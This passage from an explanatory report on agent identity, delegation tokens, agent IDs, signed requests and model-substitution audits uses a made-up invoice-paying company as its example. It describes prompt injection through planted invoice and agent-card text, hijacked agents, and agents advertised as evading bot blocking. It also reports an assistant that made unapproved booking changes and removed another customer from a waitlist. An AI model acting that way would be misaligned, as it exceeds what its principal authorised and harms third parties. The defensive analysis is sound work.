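If sub-agent 7 requests a limit of $15,000 per payment, it gets $10,000, because that is the orchestrator's own limit. If it requests permission to read the payroll, it gets no access, although the manager at the top of the chain has that right. When it tries to pay the false invoice, from a supplier the company has never used, the payment service refuses. Text planted in the invoice might lead the agent to try to add the supplier first, but that would fail too, because the manager never passed on the right to edit supplier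 records.

Narrowing does not limit total spending, however. Twenty sub-agents with $20,000 each could together spend $400,000, even though the orchestrator's limit is $60,000 and every token satisfies the rule. The company could limit each sub-agent to $3,000, but then an ordinary $8,000 invoice would fail. To allow higher limits, it needs to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol in which the system reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the total limit before issuing a single-use credential, so two sub-agents could not both claim the last $5,000.

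Token exchange doesn't enforce narrower permissions. The IETF standard only suggests using scopes to limit abuse. Scopes are also crude, because they are lists of labels such as "invoices:pay" with no obvious place for an amount or a payee. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions.

If every hand-over goes through the authorization server, the company can apply one policy and cancel permissions centrally, but each exchange adds a delay. South's white paper describes two kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuits, that an agent can narrow without contacting the issuer. With a macaroon, the holder adds a restriction, computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction, and passes on only the new signature. The next holder can add more restrictions but can't remove one, because that would require the earlier signature.

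Such tokens are harder to cancel because, if the manager withdraws the orchestrator's authority, there is no immediate way to stop the narrower tokens that other agents already hold from working. South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used. If sub-agent 7's token allowed only five payments, the sub-agent could make at most five bad ones even if the cancellation came late.

### Chains that cross company boundaries

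The account-checking agent in the last row belongs to another company, which has its own authorization server and rules. Suppose the agent asks a bank to confirm who owns the account. The bank receives a token signed by the checking company's server, with the invoice agents listed inside. McGuinness points out in *OAuth Actor Receipts* that the bank then depends on the latest issuer to have preserved the earlier part of the chain accurately. A dishonest or hacked issuer could leave out an agent or invent one. McGuinness proposes optional receipts that would give the bank independently signed evidence of the earlier hand-overs.

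The bank also needs to know how to read the chain. Token exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for extending, disclosing or validating a chain, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Their draft defines six alternatives, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. The invented company may not want the bank to learn the names of its internal agents, but the bank can't check agents it doesn't know about.

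Permissions can also change meaning when they pass between agents. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data in plain English. The accounting agent replies with its formal interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves this, and both sides have a record of it. But if the accounting agent belongs to another organisation, that organisation has to enforce the limit, and the user can't easily verify that it does.

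*Transaction Tokens* (Kasselman, 2026) addresses a more limited problem. It describes tokens that carry the identities of the user and the workload, along with the authorization details, through all the services that handle a request, but only within a trusted domain. The company could use one to connect a payment with the manager's original request after the request had passed through several internal systems. It could not use the token to extend that record to the account-checking company, which would be outside the domain.

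Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adapts the idea to chains of agents. A token service replaces the token at each hand-over and updates a separate entry about the agents, but leaves "sub" and "act" unchanged. This could confuse an investigator, because "act" in Raut's tokens would identify the actor from the start of the transaction, whereas the outermost "act" after a series of ordinary token exchanges identifies the latest actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for representing delegated actors, because existing specifications don't define a consistent one across token types. The drafts by Raut, McGuinness, and Prasad and colleagues are individual proposals, not agreed standards.

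A chain may also have several people at the top. South's white paper describes a hypothetical chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it could reveal them to everyone in the channel. The safe approach would be to limit the agent to what every member may see, but no popular protocol supports agents that several people share. Other agents outlast the session in which someone approved their task. An agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits needs a durable identity of its own, even though it acts for someone else throughout.

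### Guidance from the security agencies

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. "Principal" here has the meaning common in computer security, anything that can hold an identity, and does not refer to the person behind the agent.

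The agencies also recommend a trusted registry of agents. Operators should regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Each agent should have only the privileges its task requires, and should not be able to change them. It should be able to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. In one of the document's scenarios, which resembles the invoice example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

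The guidance is less specific about human ownership. It advises organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but it does not require a named person for each agent. The invented company could probably comply by registering all its invoice agents, giving each its own key and making the finance department responsible for them. NIST's call to bind each agent's credentials to its operator goes further. South's white paper mentions a draft extension of SCIM that includes an agent's owners in its company directory entry.

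The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers without review is hard to describe as one.

### Approvals that nobody reads

If the company wants proof that the manager agreed to its payments, it can have the agent ask the manager to approve each one. Critics object that people stop reading such requests. Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a day and the manager spends 15 seconds on each approval. That takes 4 hours and 10 minutes a day, and the manager will probably begin to click "approve" without looking. The 1,000 approvals logged each day would be very weak evidence of what the manager wanted.

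NIST compares this to a known attack on login systems, in which criminals send someone so many login requests that the person eventually accepts one. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of separate actions within seconds. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measures how often people approve agents' requests without reading them.

The usual reply is to ask for approval less often. South proposes that the user or an administrator set limits in advance, that the system enforce them automatically, and that only unusual requests go to a person. If the manager had to approve only payments above $10,000 or to new suppliers, and these made up 2% of the total, the manager would spend five minutes a day on 20 requests.

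For these cases, South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the server sends the request to the manager's phone while the agent continues with other work. The request can include a message showing the payee and the amount. Sub-agent 7 runs for only 90 seconds and might finish before the manager answers, so the orchestrator would have to keep the request open.

With fewer requests, more depends on the limits set in advance. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate an instruction such as "pay this week's invoices" into formal permissions for the manager to review. They prefer limits on resources, such as particular accounts and databases, to limits on tasks, because tasks are harder to define exactly. They also warn that the manager may overlook subtle errors in the translation, and that an attacker may use prompt injection to make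 the model write broader permissions than the manager intended. The joint guidance adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### Valid authority for an unwanted action

An agent can also stay within a valid chain of authority and still do something its principal never wanted. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an incident reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. A perfect delegation record would have let the gym trace the assistant to its user, who had asked for a booking, but it would not have shown whether the user wanted the other customer removed.

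One reply is to have the principal sign the content of the transaction as well as the permission to act. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed statements called mandates. The manager would first sign an intent mandate, for example to pay this week's invoices from suppliers on file, up to $10,000 each. A cart mandate would then cover one specific purchase. As *Provable Authority* explains, a hash ties each mandate to the transaction's contents, so the mandate would no longer match if a hijacked agent changed the payee or the amount.

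This works well if the manager reads and signs each cart mandate, but with 1,000 invoices a day the manager would again spend 4 hours on approvals. AP2 therefore lets the agent produce the cart mandate itself for tasks the user has authorised in advance, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the intent mandate. An invoice from a supplier on file for goods that never arrived would meet every condition in the example. The signed record would show that the company had authorised the payment, which would protect the payment service in a dispute but would not help the company get its money back.

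## The view that each instance should carry a record strangers can check

The invented company's payment service can look up which agents the company runs, but a bank or supplier that one of these agents contacts for the first time usually can't. Someone who gets a phone call from an agent has even less information. For such encounters, Chan and colleagues propose that each instance carry an ID that the other party can read and check. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets an inspector look up its maintenance and incident history.

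### What an ID contains

An ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second is unique to each instance. A system here means a model and the software that runs it, so the first part changes when the deployer switches to another model.

An attribute is any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. The ID can include it directly or link to it. For sub-agent 7, the four categories that Chan and colleagues list could cover:

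- behaviour, such as earlier cases in which the system paid false invoices
- properties, such as the system card and the results of tests for prompt injection
- context, such as the system prompt and any memory from earlier sessions
- relations to other instances, such as the ID of the orchestrating agent that started it.

An incident record can concern one instance, one user's instances or every version of a system. Sub-agent 7 runs for 90 seconds and starts with no history, unlike an aircraft that has flown for decades. Chan and colleagues accept that incident records for single instances would be more useful for future agents that last longer. For now, they suggest that deployers link to a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of parent and child instances. A bank that read sub-agent 7's ID before a payment would therefore learn mostly about the system.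 The instance identifier would become useful later, if someone reported the payment.

Different readers may also need different attributes. A system prompt can contain confidential details, and the bank may only need to know whether it includes a jailbreak (text meant to get a model past its safety limits). The deployer could disclose only that.

### When an instance needs a new ID

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest rules for deployers. Applied to the invoice agents, they look like this:

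| Event | Rule | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| A new session starts | Issue a new instance identifier | The orchestrator and its 20 sub-agents get 21 identifiers |
| Someone reloads a saved session | Keep the old ID, or issue a new one with a link to it | An investigator reopens sub-agent 7's session and still finds the report of the false payment |
| Someone regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | Give each branch its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor | The orchestrator produces one plan to pay a doubtful invoice and another to hold it, and the manager pursues both |
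| Software combines several instances | Give the composite a new ID, with links to its parts | Three sub-agents' sessions feed a joint session that looks for duplicate payments |
| Someone fine-tunes the system (trains it further on new data) | Issue a new system identifier, with a link to the old one | The company fine-tunes model B on its past invoices |

The rules are meant to keep information with the instances whose behaviour it could help explain. A reloaded session still contains everything the agent had read, including any planted text, so its old incidents remain relevant. Two branches develop separately after their shared past, so an error in one may reveal little about the other. If the investigator reloaded sub-agent 7's session twice and continued both copies, each copy would therefore need its own ID.

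Links between parents and children would help most with the false invoice. Starting from one bad payment, the investigator could find the orchestrator, then the other 19 sub-agents, and check whether they had received the same wrong rule.

However, somebody has to be able to record those links. Chan and colleagues point out that if a user's own program combines the outputs of two hosted systems, the deployers may not detect it. The invoice agents could have the same problem. If different companies host models A and B, model A's host sees a session that produced some text, and model B's host sees 20 new sessions from the same customer. Only the invented company's software has a record that the first session led to the other 20, so the company would have to add the links itself. It should also pass on or link to the IDs it receives from the model hosts, so that the bank can see them too.

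Users can break a link on purpose by copying the text of an old session into a new one. A deployer could try to detect this by looking for similar inputs from the same user, but Chan and colleagues consider such measures invasive and perhaps appropriate only in high-stakes settings.

### Whether to believe an ID

The bank can rely on an ID only if four conditions hold. Chan and colleagues derive three threats from these conditions and suggest existing technology to defend against each threat.

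| Condition | Threat | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID is the one its author created | Tampering: an attacker changes the ID on its way to the bank | An encrypted TLS connection |
| The stated author really wrote it | ID spoofing: an attacker writes an ID and attributes it to someone else | The author's digital signature, with a trusted third party vouching for the key |
| The ID belongs to this instance | Instance spoofing: an attacker uses a genuine ID for a different instance | A cryptographic link between the ID and the instance's output |
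| The bank trusts the author | None listed | Outside the paper's scope |

Signing the ID alone does not prevent instance spoofing, because a copy of a signed ID is as valid as the original. The deployer also has to bind the ID to particular messages, for example by signing it together with a hash of each payment request. A copied ID would then not match the attacker's own requests. Chan and colleagues take the idea of binding IDs to messages from C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable claims about origin to images and other content.

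An ID can pass all these checks and still be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the first release, so an ID with a correct link to that card would have led to an outdated description. A hijacked agent would also keep its genuine ID.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a trusted third party checks for hijacking while the agent is running. It searches the agent's interaction history for prompt injection and adds a certificate to the ID if it finds none. Unlike the safety certificate that The Box Commons proposed, this check could take place after sub-agent 7 had read the false invoice. It would be only as reliable as the method of detecting planted text, and the checker would see the whole session. Chan and colleagues concede that the checker could send the certificate directly to whoever asked for it, but the certificate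 would still need an identifier to show which instance it covered.

### Could existing tools do the same job?

In another scenario, an agent that recommends media and products to its user across many websites malfunctions and starts posting spam in forums and overloading services. The services block its ID and report it to the deployer, which shuts it down after receiving several complaints about the same instance.

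A service could instead revoke the agent's API token or block its network address. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, this would stop the agent at that service, but the agent could continue elsewhere, and the services would have no common name for reporting it. The services could also notify the user, who may be running many agents and paying little attention. IDs therefore have a plausible advantage, though the deployer may ignore the reports. The advantage also applies mainly to agents that keep running. Sub-agent 7 would have finished before anyone could shut it down, so the reports would only help trace its parent.

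The case for IDs is weaker in the scam-call scenario. A user starts an agent that creates sub-agents, possibly with several deployers, and has them call victims through a telephone service. The service stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. After victims complain, the police follow the parent links back to the original agent and its user.

If the telephone service had recorded the sub-agents' network addresses, the police could also ask internet providers to trace them. Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs might save time here but would not necessarily enable an otherwise impossible investigation. A scammer also has an incentive to choose a deployer that issues no IDs, or to run the agents on private hardware. To prevent this, they suggest that the telephone service could require an ID before connecting any calls.

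### Why the proposal stops at experiments

Despite that answer, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments rather than a universal requirement. IDs burden deployers and create privacy and other risks for users, and their wider effects are uncertain. If attackers could forge IDs, relying on them too much could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves. A requirement could also shut out people who run their own agents without a deployer.

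The paper therefore favours IDs in settings where an agent can do much harm, such as large financial transactions and contact with people. Paying supplier invoices would probably qualify. A payment service could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs. This would put some pressure on deployers to adopt IDs, but a patient scammer could still use the service by staying under the limit.

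HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, is a precedent for adopting IDs without a central mandate. Browsers began to warn users about sites without it, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt automated issuing certificates. Chan and colleagues suggest that a similar service could issue IDs to people who run their own agents. The comparison is limited because a browser can safely reject a site with an invalid certificate, whereas Chan and colleagues find it unclear what information in an AI's ID should lead anyone to refuse to deal with it.

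### What agents disclosed at the end of 2025

A year later, agents on the open web were still far from carrying such records. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI. Makers of business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers, so the invented company would have to decide whether its agents should identify themselves to suppliers.

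A website can usually judge who is visiting from the user-agent string, a line of text a program sends to identify itself, and the network (IP) address. Only 7 of the 30 agents had published, stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. Six looked like human visitors because they used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some agents may have disclosed more or less than their documentation suggested.

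Some of this concealment was deliberate. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past systems for blocking bots and browse "like a human". Perplexity argued that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant, and so need not follow robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a site should avoid. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Whether a shop is entitled to know that its customer is software is a policy question that a signature format can't settle. But a site that wants to admit honest agents and keep out impostors needs better evidence than an identifying string that anyone can copy.

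### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth provides such evidence for agents that want sites to recognise them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol, which requires no earlier contact between the agent and the site. Suppose sub-agent 7 visits a supplier's website to download a missing invoice:

1. The company has published a public key at a fixed web address.
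2. The sub-agent sends its request with that address, an expiry time and a signature. The signature covers at least the address and the name of the supplier's site.
3. The supplier's server fetches the key from the address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
4. The supplier decides whether to admit, slow down or block the request.

The identifier is the address where the key is published. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that the signer holds a key published there, but not who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. If the company publishes its keys at the standard location on its own domain, a supplier that knows who owns the domain can infer the operator. The 20 sub-agents would normally share the key, so the supplier could not tell them apart.

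Web Bot Auth therefore identifies a service, in practice an operator or one of its agent products, rather than an instance. An operator that wants sites to distinguish two agents should give them separate keys and addresses. In principle it could do this for every instance, but then each site would have to fetch a new key for every 90-second sub-agent that visited.

The protocol has no equivalent of a parent link either. If an agent uses a browser hosted by another company and both sign the request, the site can tell that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorized the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other specifications.

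Web Bot Auth is also designed for honest operators. An operator whose agents get blocked can abandon its address and set up another, and the protocol doesn't prevent this. If a request is unsigned, the site learns nothing about its sender, who may be a person. Web Bot Auth therefore does less than Chan and colleagues' proposal, which would let several services report the same misbehaving instance to its deployer. But it does help a site recognise a visitor that behaved well last time.

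Companies began using the protocol before the IETF working group adopted its first draft on 1 September 2026. CHEQ reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026 and that Google began signing requests from its bots in June. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* also lists Browserbase and Manus as signers, so ChatGPT Agent is no longer the only agent in the Index that signs. On the receiving side, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, whose servers handle traffic for many websites. Akamai checks the signature before a request reaches the site and lets the site's owner choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block verified bots.

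These reports come from companies that sell related services, and they name adopters but don't measure what share of agent traffic is signed. Lumar describes the protocol as "still niche on the open web", although Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, signs agent traffic by default.

### Signed agent cards

While Web Bot Auth helps a site recognise a visiting agent, agent cards help an agent find another agent and decide whether to send it work. The cards are part of A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that lets agents built by different companies work together. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server that offers an agent publishes a card that includes the agent's web address. The invoice agents could read such a card to learn where to send requests to the outside account-checking agent.

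An attacker who can substitute a false card can divert those requests. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide published by the foundation that hosts the protocol, describes an attack in which the false card copies everything in a trusted one except the web address. In another attack, the card's description contains planted instructions that reach the model when the client agent reads the card.

The publisher signs the card to guard against changes. Before signing, the publisher puts the file into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of entries, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.

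Signing is optional, however. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that publishers may sign their cards and clients should verify signatures when they are present. If a client follows only this rule, an attacker could change the address and delete the signature, so the invented company would have to insist on signed cards. It would also need to know whose key to expect. Lumar's *A2A agent card* describes a check for cards signed with test keys from published standards, since the private halves of those keys are public and anyone could have made the signature.

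Ghumare warns that a valid signature protects a card's contents but doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work. A publisher's signature also wouldn't make a planted instruction harmless.

A card identifies an agent as a service, so if the account-checking company runs a thousand copies behind one address, they all share the card. A2A also gives each task an ID and can group related tasks under a context ID, which comes closer to identifying an instance. The invented company could quote a task ID when complaining about a wrong answer, but it would need the other company's records to find out which process and model had handled the task.

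Waxell, a vendor, relays the foundation's statement that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Staufer and colleagues found support for it in six of the 30 agents they studied, and all six were business platforms. Neither figure shows how many organisations publish cards or how many of those cards are signed.

Parent links are missing here too. *A2A Trust* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, describes an agent that starts a second agent, which then contacts an outside service. According to the proposal, no current standard defines how the service can verify that the first agent legitimately started the second. The bank in the invoice example would have this problem if sub-agent 7 claimed to come from the company's orchestrator.

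### Proposed registries

A2A has no standard registry either, so an agent looking for a trustworthy partner must already know the partner's address or rely on someone's catalogue. Several people have proposed public registries to fill such gaps, but they disagree about what to register.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry modelled on the system for internet domain names. Competing registrars would enrol agents, registry operators would keep the databases, and a governing body would set policy. Where possible, each identity would depend on a security chip or similar component whose key nobody can copy. Someone who wanted a thousand such identities would need a thousand devices, so creating many fake agents would be expensive. Agents without suitable hardware could register at a lower level of trust.

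This would identify a lasting agent but not necessarily its operator, because Drake's design allows human operators but does not require them. The design suits a delivery robot better than sub-agent 7. Twenty sub-agents on one server with one chip could not each have a hardware-backed identity. They could register at the lower level, but Drake intends every identity to be permanent, so the invented company's sub-agents would add 7.3 million permanent entries a year.

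*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) comes closer to the records that Chan and colleagues wanted. AGTP is a proposed protocol for agents' requests, and the draft assigns separate identifiers to the agent, its owner, the session, the task and each action. The owner's identifier must lead to the legal identity of a person or organisation, and a server should refuse any request that lacks it. Each response produces a signed record that contains the identifiers and a hash of the agent's previous record. Under the draft's rules, a missing previous record counts as evidence of forgery or omission.

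With these records, the investigator could connect the false payment to the invented company, to the invoice agent and, if the company had filled in the optional session and task identifiers, to sub-agent 7's batch. But the hash chain can split when copies run in parallel. If all 20 sub-agents share one agent identifier, two that act at the same moment may link their records to the same previous one. To prevent this, the company would have to make the sub-agents take turns or register each one as a separate agent.

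Drake's and Hood's drafts are individual proposals, not standards, and their May versions were set to expire in late November 2026. Hood's draft defines ten identifiers, but none identifies the model or its version, which Chan and colleagues' system identifier was meant to reflect. If a recent update to model B caused the false payment, the investigator could follow Hood's chain to the right session and still not know which version of the model ran in it.

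## The view that identity must reach the model itself

Sub-agent 7's program sends the text of each invoice over the network to a service that runs model B, and acts on the answer. The company's certificate identifies the program, and the service's certificate identifies the service's server. Both certificates would stay valid if the service replaced model B with a cheaper model. On the fourth view, an agent's identity should therefore specify which weights produced its output, in a form others can check.

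A replacement may be a modified version of the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that a service may quantise the weights (store each number less precisely to save memory), fine-tune them or watermark the output, possibly without telling its customers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a busy service may divert some requests to another model to spread the load.

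Suppose the company tested model B on 1,000 false invoices before it let its agents make payments. The results apply to the weights it tested. If the service now runs different weights, an ID of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed would link to test results for a model that isn't running.

Relays resell access to many developers' models, often below the official price, and have the clearest motive to substitute one model for another. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) explains that a relay decrypts each request, chooses where to forward it, and controls the model name that appears in the response. A customer who reads "model B" there must trust the relay to name the model truthfully.

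### Hashes, signatures and what they leave open

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | Whether two files are identical | Which file a server is using |
| Developer's signature on a published model | That the file came from the developer unaltered | Which file a server is using |
| Attestation by secure hardware | That a particular machine loaded weights with a known hash | Whether a given answer came from that machine, unless the machine signs its answers |
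| Statistical test of outputs | Whether a service's answers differ from a reference model's by more than chance | Why they differ, and where any single answer came from |

A hash included in a response doesn't prove which model produced it. Suppose the developer of model B publishes the hash of its weights, and the service includes the same hash in every response. A relay that runs a smaller model can copy the published hash into its responses too. To check the hash, the company would have to compute it from the file the server has loaded, which is on somebody else's machine.

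A hash also doesn't show how much two model files differ. Changing one number in the file changes the hash completely, just as replacing the whole model would. A mismatch could therefore mean a harmless repackaging or a much weaker model.

To sign a model, the developer signs the hashes of all its files, and anyone who downloads the files can check the signature. This prevents an outsider from publishing an altered copy under the developer's name. Signing helps most if the company runs model B on its own servers, because the company can then check the files before loading them and record the hash in its logs. A customer of a closed model never receives the files, and the signature does not cover the text that a server produces from them.

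### Secure hardware

The attestation in earlier sections covered ordinary software. Extending it to the weights requires a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. In the invented company, it could work like this:

1. The developer publishes the hashes of model B's weights and of the software that runs it.
2. The service loads both inside the protected environment. The hardware records their hashes and signs the record with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
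3. The company checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.
4. The protected software signs each answer together with a hash of the request, so that nobody on the way can swap in an answer from another model.

This largely answers the objection that developers must keep their weights secret, because the company learns only the hash and cannot reconstruct the weights from it. But the company also has to know what the surrounding software does with the weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that the scheme needs open-source components and some way to distribute or verify model hashes.

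The slowdown from the protection seems modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the start of an answer by 16%. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The experiment did not cover large models spread over many chips, which might behave differently.

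The greater obstacle is that the service has to take part. Cai and colleagues say the main barrier is that attestation depends on special hardware and willing providers. A relay that profits from substituting models has no reason to volunteer for it, so customers would have to refuse services without attestation. They would also have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the service.

A cryptographic proof that a particular model computed an answer would remove the need to trust a manufacturer. However, Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, a tiny fraction of model B's size.

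### Recomputing an answer

An auditor who has a copy of the weights can run the same request again and compare the outputs. Randomness in the model's output makes this comparison difficult, but the auditor can repeat the random choices if the service discloses its seed, the number that determines them.

Even then, answers may not match. Cai and colleagues turned off random choice and sent 100 requests to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small models. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Different chips and software round numbers differently, which can change one word and then everything after it. A check therefore has to tolerate small numerical differences. *DiFR* (2025) develops such checks and distinguishes those that use a shared seed from statistical tests, which only check whether the answers fit the reference model's usual pattern.

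Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities the strongest software evidence, because even quantisation changes them. But they too vary between machines, the auditor needs the reference weights to compute probabilities for comparison, and a service can stop reporting them.

### Testing answers without the weights

Most customers can only send requests and read answers. Gao and colleagues treat these customers' problem as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations could come from the same source. The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the unknown service, using the same prompts and settings. The auditor then tests the hypothesis that both sets come from one distribution, meaning that every possible answer is equally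 likely to come from the copy and the service.

Single answers vary too much to compare directly, so the test compares averages. It uses a function k, called a kernel, that measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same piece of text. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the reference's answers, plus the average similarity within the service's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two:

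MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are independent answers from the reference distribution P, q and q′ are answers from the service's distribution Q, and E is the average. If P and Q are the same, answers are as similar between the groups as within them, so the result is zero.

Suppose the company asks what to do with an invoice, in four words, three times each:

| Reference copy of model B | Unknown service |
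|---|---|
| pay the supplier today | send the supplier money |
| pay the supplier Friday | send the supplier funds |
| pay the invoice today | send a supplier money |

The three possible pairs of reference answers agree at 3, 3 and 2 positions, an average of 8/3. The pairs of service answers also average 8/3. The nine pairs that combine one answer from each column agree at 12 positions in total, an average of 4/3. So the estimated MMD is 8/3 + 8/3 − 2 × 4/3, or about 2.67.

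To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor recalculates the MMD for each of the 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three. Only the original grouping and the same grouping with the sides swapped give a value as high as 2.67, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2 in 20, or 10%. Auditors commonly require 5% or less, so three answers from each side are too few, however different they look.

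Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. It detected known changes to open models, mostly quantisation and watermarks, at a median rate of 77.4%. When they swapped in a different model, it detected the swap every time except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75%. It also detected fine-tuning on an unrelated set of programming examples, often after a single pass through the data.

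### What auditors found in commercial services

In the summer of 2024, the same researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers a particular model) from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at full precision and at the common 16-bit precision. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both, and 11 of the 31 did. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. The provider Together, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

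Later studies examined resellers, whose customers know even less. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow" services that sell unofficial access to well-known models, and found them in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, so a cheated customer would have struggled to find anyone to hold responsible. The study tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with LLMmap, an existing model fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and identifies a model by matching the style of its answers to known models.

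*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selects questions about obscure facts that a model answers the same way every time but that other models tend to answer differently. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one if the model repeats it reliably. The auditor measures how often the genuine model disagrees with its own earlier answers, and flags a service that disagrees with those answers significantly more often. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with itself on 1.3% of questions, while an endpoint sold under that name on one platform disagreed on 43.8%.

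For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the genuine version could answer but cheaper models often could not. They then tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

| Study | What it tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints from nine providers of open models | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three shadow services | 11 (46%) |
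| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on six relay platforms | 7 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays | 9 (45%) |

None of the studies drew a random sample, and they used different tests, so these percentages don't estimate how common substitution is. A flag doesn't prove fraud either. At one shadow service, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, which looks like a profitable swap. But another endpoint, sold as GPT-5-mini, matched the larger GPT-5. A reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than it sold, so the method may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, half of them genuine. It wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 3% of decisions and missed substitutes in 5%, while the MMD test missed 19%.

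It is also unclear whether a low price is a warning sign. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten others, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy. The best comparison comes from Fang and colleagues, who found seven platforms that sold the same Claude models at two prices. For Claude Opus 4.6, they flagged the cheaper tier on five platforms and the more expensive tier on one.

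### Cost and repeated testing

Cost is no longer a serious objection to testing. Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar on each audit in 2024. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs it examined. The auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models have persistent preferences among such options, and five questions asked 50 times each were enough to tell apart nearly all pairs of the 16 models tested. The auditor must first collect 5,000 answers from the genuine model, which costs up to 96 cents, but can reuse them in later audits.

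The company would need to test repeatedly, because a relay can change models at any time. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. They could not tell how many of these changes came from the relays rather than from chance. At 4.8 cents an audit, hourly testing would cost the company about $420 a year.

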